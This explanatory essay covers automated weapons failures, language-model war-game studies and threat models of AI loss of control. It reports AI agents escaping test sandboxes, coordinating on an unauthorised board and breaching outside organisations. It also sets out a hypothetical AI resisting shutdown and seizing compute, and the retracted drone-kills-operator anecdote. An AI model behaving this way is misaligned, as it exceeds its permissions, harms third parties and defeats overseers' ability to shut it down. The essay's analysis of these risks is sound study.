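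On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait with a failed transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to friendly forces. The computers of a US Patriot missile battery classed the descending jet as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew thought the battery was under attack and fired, killing both airmen. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had believed they were acting in self-defense, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A British inquiry found that the computers' definition of such a missile was too broad, and that the US Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computers would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course.

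On 24 March another battery locked its radar on an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the radar. In early April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy Hornet over central Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

The military investigation of White's death blamed operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a 2004 news report preserved in the AI Incident Database. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives more weight to the machine's role in his book *Army of None* (2018). In his account, the screen showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The two accounts are compatible, since the officer's order would have been harmless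 if the battery hadn't been in automatic mode.

The mistakes are easier to understand given how few real targets there were. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign, more than 4,000 for each of the nine Iraqi missiles that the Patriots engaged. If every flight had passed within range of a battery and the computers had mistaken one in 10,000 for a missile, they would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of all alarms would have been about friendly aircraft.

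After the shootings, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode and told pilots to answer the Patriots' challenge with unencrypted signals, which were more reliable, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. But an enemy can imitate an unencrypted signal more easily, and a crew that approves every shot may be too slow against a large missile attack. The board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

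The human crew approved firing on the Tornado because they had little information besides the computers' classification. The problem continued after the Iraq war. In December 2024, an American warship in the Red Sea mistook a US Navy Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down, though both aviators ejected safely, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

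### The drone that did not kill its operator

A much more famous case of a weapon turning on its own side never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile launchers. He said the drone killed its operator when the operator forbade an attack and, after its trainers taught it not to do that, destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages.

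The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. The story illustrates a real design problem, because a system that earns points only for destroyed targets gains no points by preserving a link that might be used to stop it. But the story is not evidence that any military drone has behaved this way.

### Escalation at machine speed

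The Patriot errors were local, and commanders could change the rules the next day. They would have less time to do so if automated systems on two sides were reacting to each other.

The usual comparison is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A fund manager's program was selling many futures contracts, which are bets on the level of the market, and other companies' programs reacted to the falling price and to each other. In one 14-second stretch, high-speed trading firms exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Although nobody had intended a crash, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss, all within about half an hour. The futures price stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd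 prices.

Scharre calls the military equivalent a "flash war". Suppose each side's software responds to every hostile act with one that is 20 percent stronger. The 30th response is 1.2³⁰, or about 237, times as strong as the act that began the exchange. If each response takes a second, an officer who needs half a minute to understand the situation will be too late. If people take five minutes to approve each response, the same sequence lasts two and a half hours, which is long enough for a phone call between governments. If each response is instead 20 percent weaker than the last, the exchange dies out by itself at any speed.

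In a real conflict, ammunition runs out and most missiles take minutes to arrive. Escalation between machines would therefore be fastest in jamming and cyberattacks, or between air defences and drone swarms. It would also require both governments to let software respond without human approval, and no two rivals are publicly known to have done so.

The comparison with markets is still worrying because an exchange can pause trading and cancel trades, but no authority can pause both sides in a war or cancel what they have done. Trading companies' programs also interact every day, whereas armies keep their software secret, so two automated forces might first interact in a real crisis. Governments can reduce the danger by keeping people in charge of the decisions that would do the most damage. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to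 use nuclear weapons, though the agreement has no means of verification.

### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces are more likely to use a language model for advice in a crisis than to put it in command. Its advice could still matter a great deal if staff had little time to question it, so researchers have tested how such models behave in war games.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of a single model run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day a nation could choose from 27 actions, including trade deals, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. They tested five models this way in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each combination 10 times, for a total of 150 simulations.

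The researchers then scored the actions, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-3.5 had the sharpest rise, with its average score in the neutral scenario going from 10.15 to 26.02. The paper calls this a 256 percent increase, but the increase was 156 percent; the final score was 256 percent of the starting one. In the other groups, most changes between start and finish were too small to rule out chance.

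Nuclear strikes were rare for most models. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none, and strikes made up about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the actions chosen by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The exception was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 percent of its actions were nuclear, and it once justified a strike with "We have it! Let's use it." This is a strong argument for safety training, but armies are unlikely to use a model without it in their headquarters.

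These models are now long out of date, and the results are best read as history. The game also had features that encouraged conflict. Some nations had instructions to overturn the world order and others to preserve it, and another language model wrote the consequences of each move. Rivera and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. A follow-up, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), made two simple changes to the same game and substantially reduced the escalation. So how aggressively a model acts depends partly on how its users set it up, and an army that knows about the problem can control that setup.

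In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear power in a crisis with one rival. In every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, a total of 21 games and 329 turns. To represent accidents, the program randomly replaced some choices with more violent ones, and the opponent could not tell that these were accidents.

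The models used tactical nuclear weapons far more often than Rivera's had. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Both sides sent nuclear signals in 95 percent of games, but that figure includes alerts and other threats, so it is not a rate of nuclear strikes. Full strategic nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 had picked a lesser step, once a final warning and once an expanded nuclear campaign, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes misleadingly describe these two wars as GPT-5.2's own choices.

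Deadlines made the biggest difference. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game. In games with a set final turn, it used them every time and won 75 percent. Claude won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline. An army that tested a model only in exercises without deadlines could therefore misjudge how the model would behave in a real crisis.

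No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minor gesture to surrender. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, in about 7 percent of choices. Nuclear threats usually failed, with the opponent backing down after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

There are several reasons not to apply those percentages to real governments. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and no people played the same game for comparison. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. A model loses nothing in a simulated nuclear war, while real leaders could lose their families and cities in a real one. Every match had a clear winner, which may have led the models to treat the game as a contest.

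Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that, unlike his own, compared language models with humans. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. These studies give good reason to keep language models away from decisions about escalation, especially under a deadline. They are much weaker evidence about how likely a model is to start a war when officers, ministers and allies can all reject its advice.

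### What would have to happen before an army fought an AI

So far, a state has always been responsible for the machines. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades cases in which nobody is properly in charge by their severity. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but not a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible.

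Only the upper grades could give armed forces something to fight, and several things would all have to go wrong first:

1. The AI resists shutdown. It hides, copies itself, or blocks the people trying to turn it off. If it doesn't, its owner can end the incident with an ordinary command.
2. It keeps access to compute. To go on running, it must hold on to its owner's data centre or find other machines.
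3. It can cause physical harm. It might do this through weapons, robots or water and power systems, or by getting people to act for it.
4. It defeats civilian responses. Companies, police and cyber-security agencies try to stop it and fail, so that a government sees force as the remaining option.

A battle requires all four steps, so it is much less likely than any one of them. If each step had a one-in-three chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1.2 percent. But an AI clever enough to resist shutdown would probably also be good at finding compute and evading the police, so the steps aren't independent. If the chance of resisting shutdown were one in three, and each later step then had an 80 percent chance, the chance of all four would be about 17 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a sound way to measure the real ones.

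### The agent incidents of 2026

The closest real event so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, when they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

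The agents acted in ways their operators didn't intend, and they cooperated on a scale that OpenAI hadn't planned for. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

However, the incident lacked most of what an army would need to see. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew, and there is no known report that they managed to prevent it from doing so. The agents had entered another company's systems, but they presumably still depended on OpenAI's compute. Nobody was hurt, and the two companies and outside investigators handled the incident without any known use of force. By the playbook's grades, it was probably a deviation, though a serious one.

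Similar incidents occurred that year. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, and that harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run, according to Press Trust of India.

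Almost all of these agents were in tests or training, often with instructions to attack something, so the incidents don't show that an AI used for office work would do the same. But agents may be becoming more likely to attack beyond their assigned targets. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The testers had turned off Astra's cyber safeguards, so the public version should behave better.

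### Rehearsing a robot insurgency

In spring 2025 RAND began a series of four exercises about a much worse incident. Participants played the president's most senior security advisers for two hours. RAND lists 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

In the first part, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents with no known motive had carried out the attack. The agents were now spreading through computer systems worldwide and had taken control of factories.

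The players struggled mainly because the right response depended on who had attacked. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The United States could hardly do both, since China would probably not cooperate with a country that was mobilising against it. A wrong guess in the first week could therefore start a war over an attack that neither country had made.

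The Hugging Face incident makes this concern more credible. OpenAI took about as long to trace the July attack to its own agents as the players had to wait for an answer, even though it had far better access to the evidence than a government would have when investigating someone else's AI.

The players also found they had few tools against the AI. They wanted to shut down the infected machines without stopping everything else, but they didn't know which machines were vulnerable or whether the government could turn them off. Many of the machines belong to private companies, and some come from abroad. The options players considered ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two of the exercises, they disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous robots, because people might wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.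 Players in all four exercises wanted a back channel to Beijing that the two governments had set up in advance.

The RAND exercise is mainly useful as a test of preparation. It can't show how likely a rogue AI is, because RAND designed the scenario to include one. Participants concluded that the United States had no plan for responding to such an attack, whoever was behind it, and lacked the means to carry out a plan.

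### Options of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival. The paper considers a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and software that would hunt the AI.

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces a pulse of radio energy that creates sudden voltages in wires. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field to a tenth, leaving about 50 volts across the same wire. Large computing facilities often have heavy walls and few windows, so the servers might survive. Long power lines pick up much more of the pulse,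 so the attack might do more harm to the public electricity supply than to the AI's chips.

The area of strong effect is also fairly small, about 100,000 square kilometres per detonation. Vermeer estimates that covering the continental United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them. Other nuclear powers could not easily tell the operation from a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer doubts that a pulse is a viable option, and that doubt seems justified.

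Shutting down the internet would be less violent but perhaps no easier. A government could try to disrupt it in several ways:

- It could make the biggest network companies stop telling other networks how to reach them. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, so Washington would need their cooperation or some way to compel it.
- It could turn off the root servers, the top level of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. But many networks keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would continue for about a day. An AI could also use the numbers directly.
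- It could disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 active exchanges and over 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would stop most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Every version of an internet shutdown would hurt people immediately, because payments, hospitals and traffic control depend on the internet. A shutdown would slow the AI's spread but not destroy it, and the people trying to remove the AI would have to coordinate without the internet.

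The third option is to release other software against the AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the AI needs. Another would look for the AI and delete it. Such tools could cause less damage than a nuclear explosion, but no tested version exists. A program that spreads and changes by itself could also get out of control.

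Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would usually be better when officials know where the AI is running. The 2026 strikes on Russian and Gulf data centres show how easily one can be stopped, but if officials can get to the building, a technician can shut it down instead. Armed forces would be needed mainly if the data centre was in a hostile country or defended by armed people or machines.

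### Whether any of this is realistic

Many sceptics think an AI at war with humanity would soon defeat itself, because chips fail, power stations need fuel, and people do nearly all the repairs. RAND's study of extinction risks argues similarly that if an AI killed enough people, the infrastructure it depends on "would almost certainly shut down" (quoted in The Sociable, a technology news site).

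That is a good argument against extinction in the near future, but a weaker one against catastrophe. An AI could do terrible damage before its hardware wore out, and it could pay or deceive people to keep the machines running. The argument also weakens as robots improve. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments prepare for that trend. Vermeer's scenario for last-resort measures therefore assumes an AI that can survive without human maintenance, which no current system can do.

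Others doubt that an AI could achieve much through hacking. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations and been useful mainly for tactical purposes. Stuxnet, for example, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges but didn't stop its nuclear programme. Sulmeyer expects AI to change the conditions that have limited cyberattacks, some more than others. The record of past cyberattacks is therefore weaker evidence of what thousands of AI agents working together could do.

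A leading model also needs a lot of compute, and its electricity use is hard to hide from whoever pays the bill. The usual reply is that the model could spread to other places. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and that a rogue AI could quickly copy itself to any servers it could use. This is a real difficulty, but the copies would still need AI chips, and a cloud company can disconnect a customer it doesn't recognise. An AI would have to deceive many such companies at once, or find one that didn't care who its customers were.

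Some researchers think better defences could keep even a superintelligence from doing serious harm. A RAND paper gives an optimistic assessment of protecting American infrastructure this way. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses that paper and supports the attempt because the same defences would work against a hostile government or criminals who controlled a powerful AI. Better protection for power and water systems is therefore worth paying for even if the sceptics are right about rogue AI.

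The sceptics have the stronger case about the present, since no known AI incident has come close to requiring a military response. Their case is weaker when they assume this will never change. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in March 2025 a RAND expert warned American lawmakers about an AI that could break out of its confinement, act across cyberspace and, at the extreme, resist being turned off. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of their confinement and acted across cyberspace on a small scale.

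### Who is supposed to prepare

In the United States, an attack by a rogue AI would at first look like any other cyberattack. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI finds and pursues the attacker in a major cyber incident, the Department of Homeland Security helps the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. This arrangement assumes that the attacker is a person the FBI can arrest or a government Washington can punish, and a rogue AI would be neither.

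Several bodies have been given parts of the problem since then:

| Body | Task |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Commerce Department | Tests advanced models and helps bring AI into the standards for responding to cyber incidents |
| A Pentagon steering committee on future AI, which Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act | Studies AI more advanced than today's, including AGI, and its risks for the armed forces |
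| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives reports from AI developers of serious safety incidents, including some losses of control |
| AI Security Institute, in the UK's technology department | Tests models and researches loss of control |
| The European Union's AI Office | Receives reports of serious incidents from the developers of the most powerful models |

Most of this work consists of testing models and collecting reports. No public document clearly makes one American agency responsible for deciding when to disconnect a data centre or call in the armed forces against a rogue AI. In October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The force could take on that role, but Clayton's appointment alone doesn't give him the power to turn off a private company's computers.

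*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments help companies protect their models from theft and build safety into systems from the start, which would reduce the number of emergencies. RAND's exercise suggests that preparing for the emergencies that still happen is more urgent, especially by developing a way to trace an attack to an AI within hours and a tested procedure for shutting down particular machines.

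The new channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents is close to what RAND's players asked for. It would be tested most in the first days of an attack, when each government might still suspect the other and would have to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the attack.
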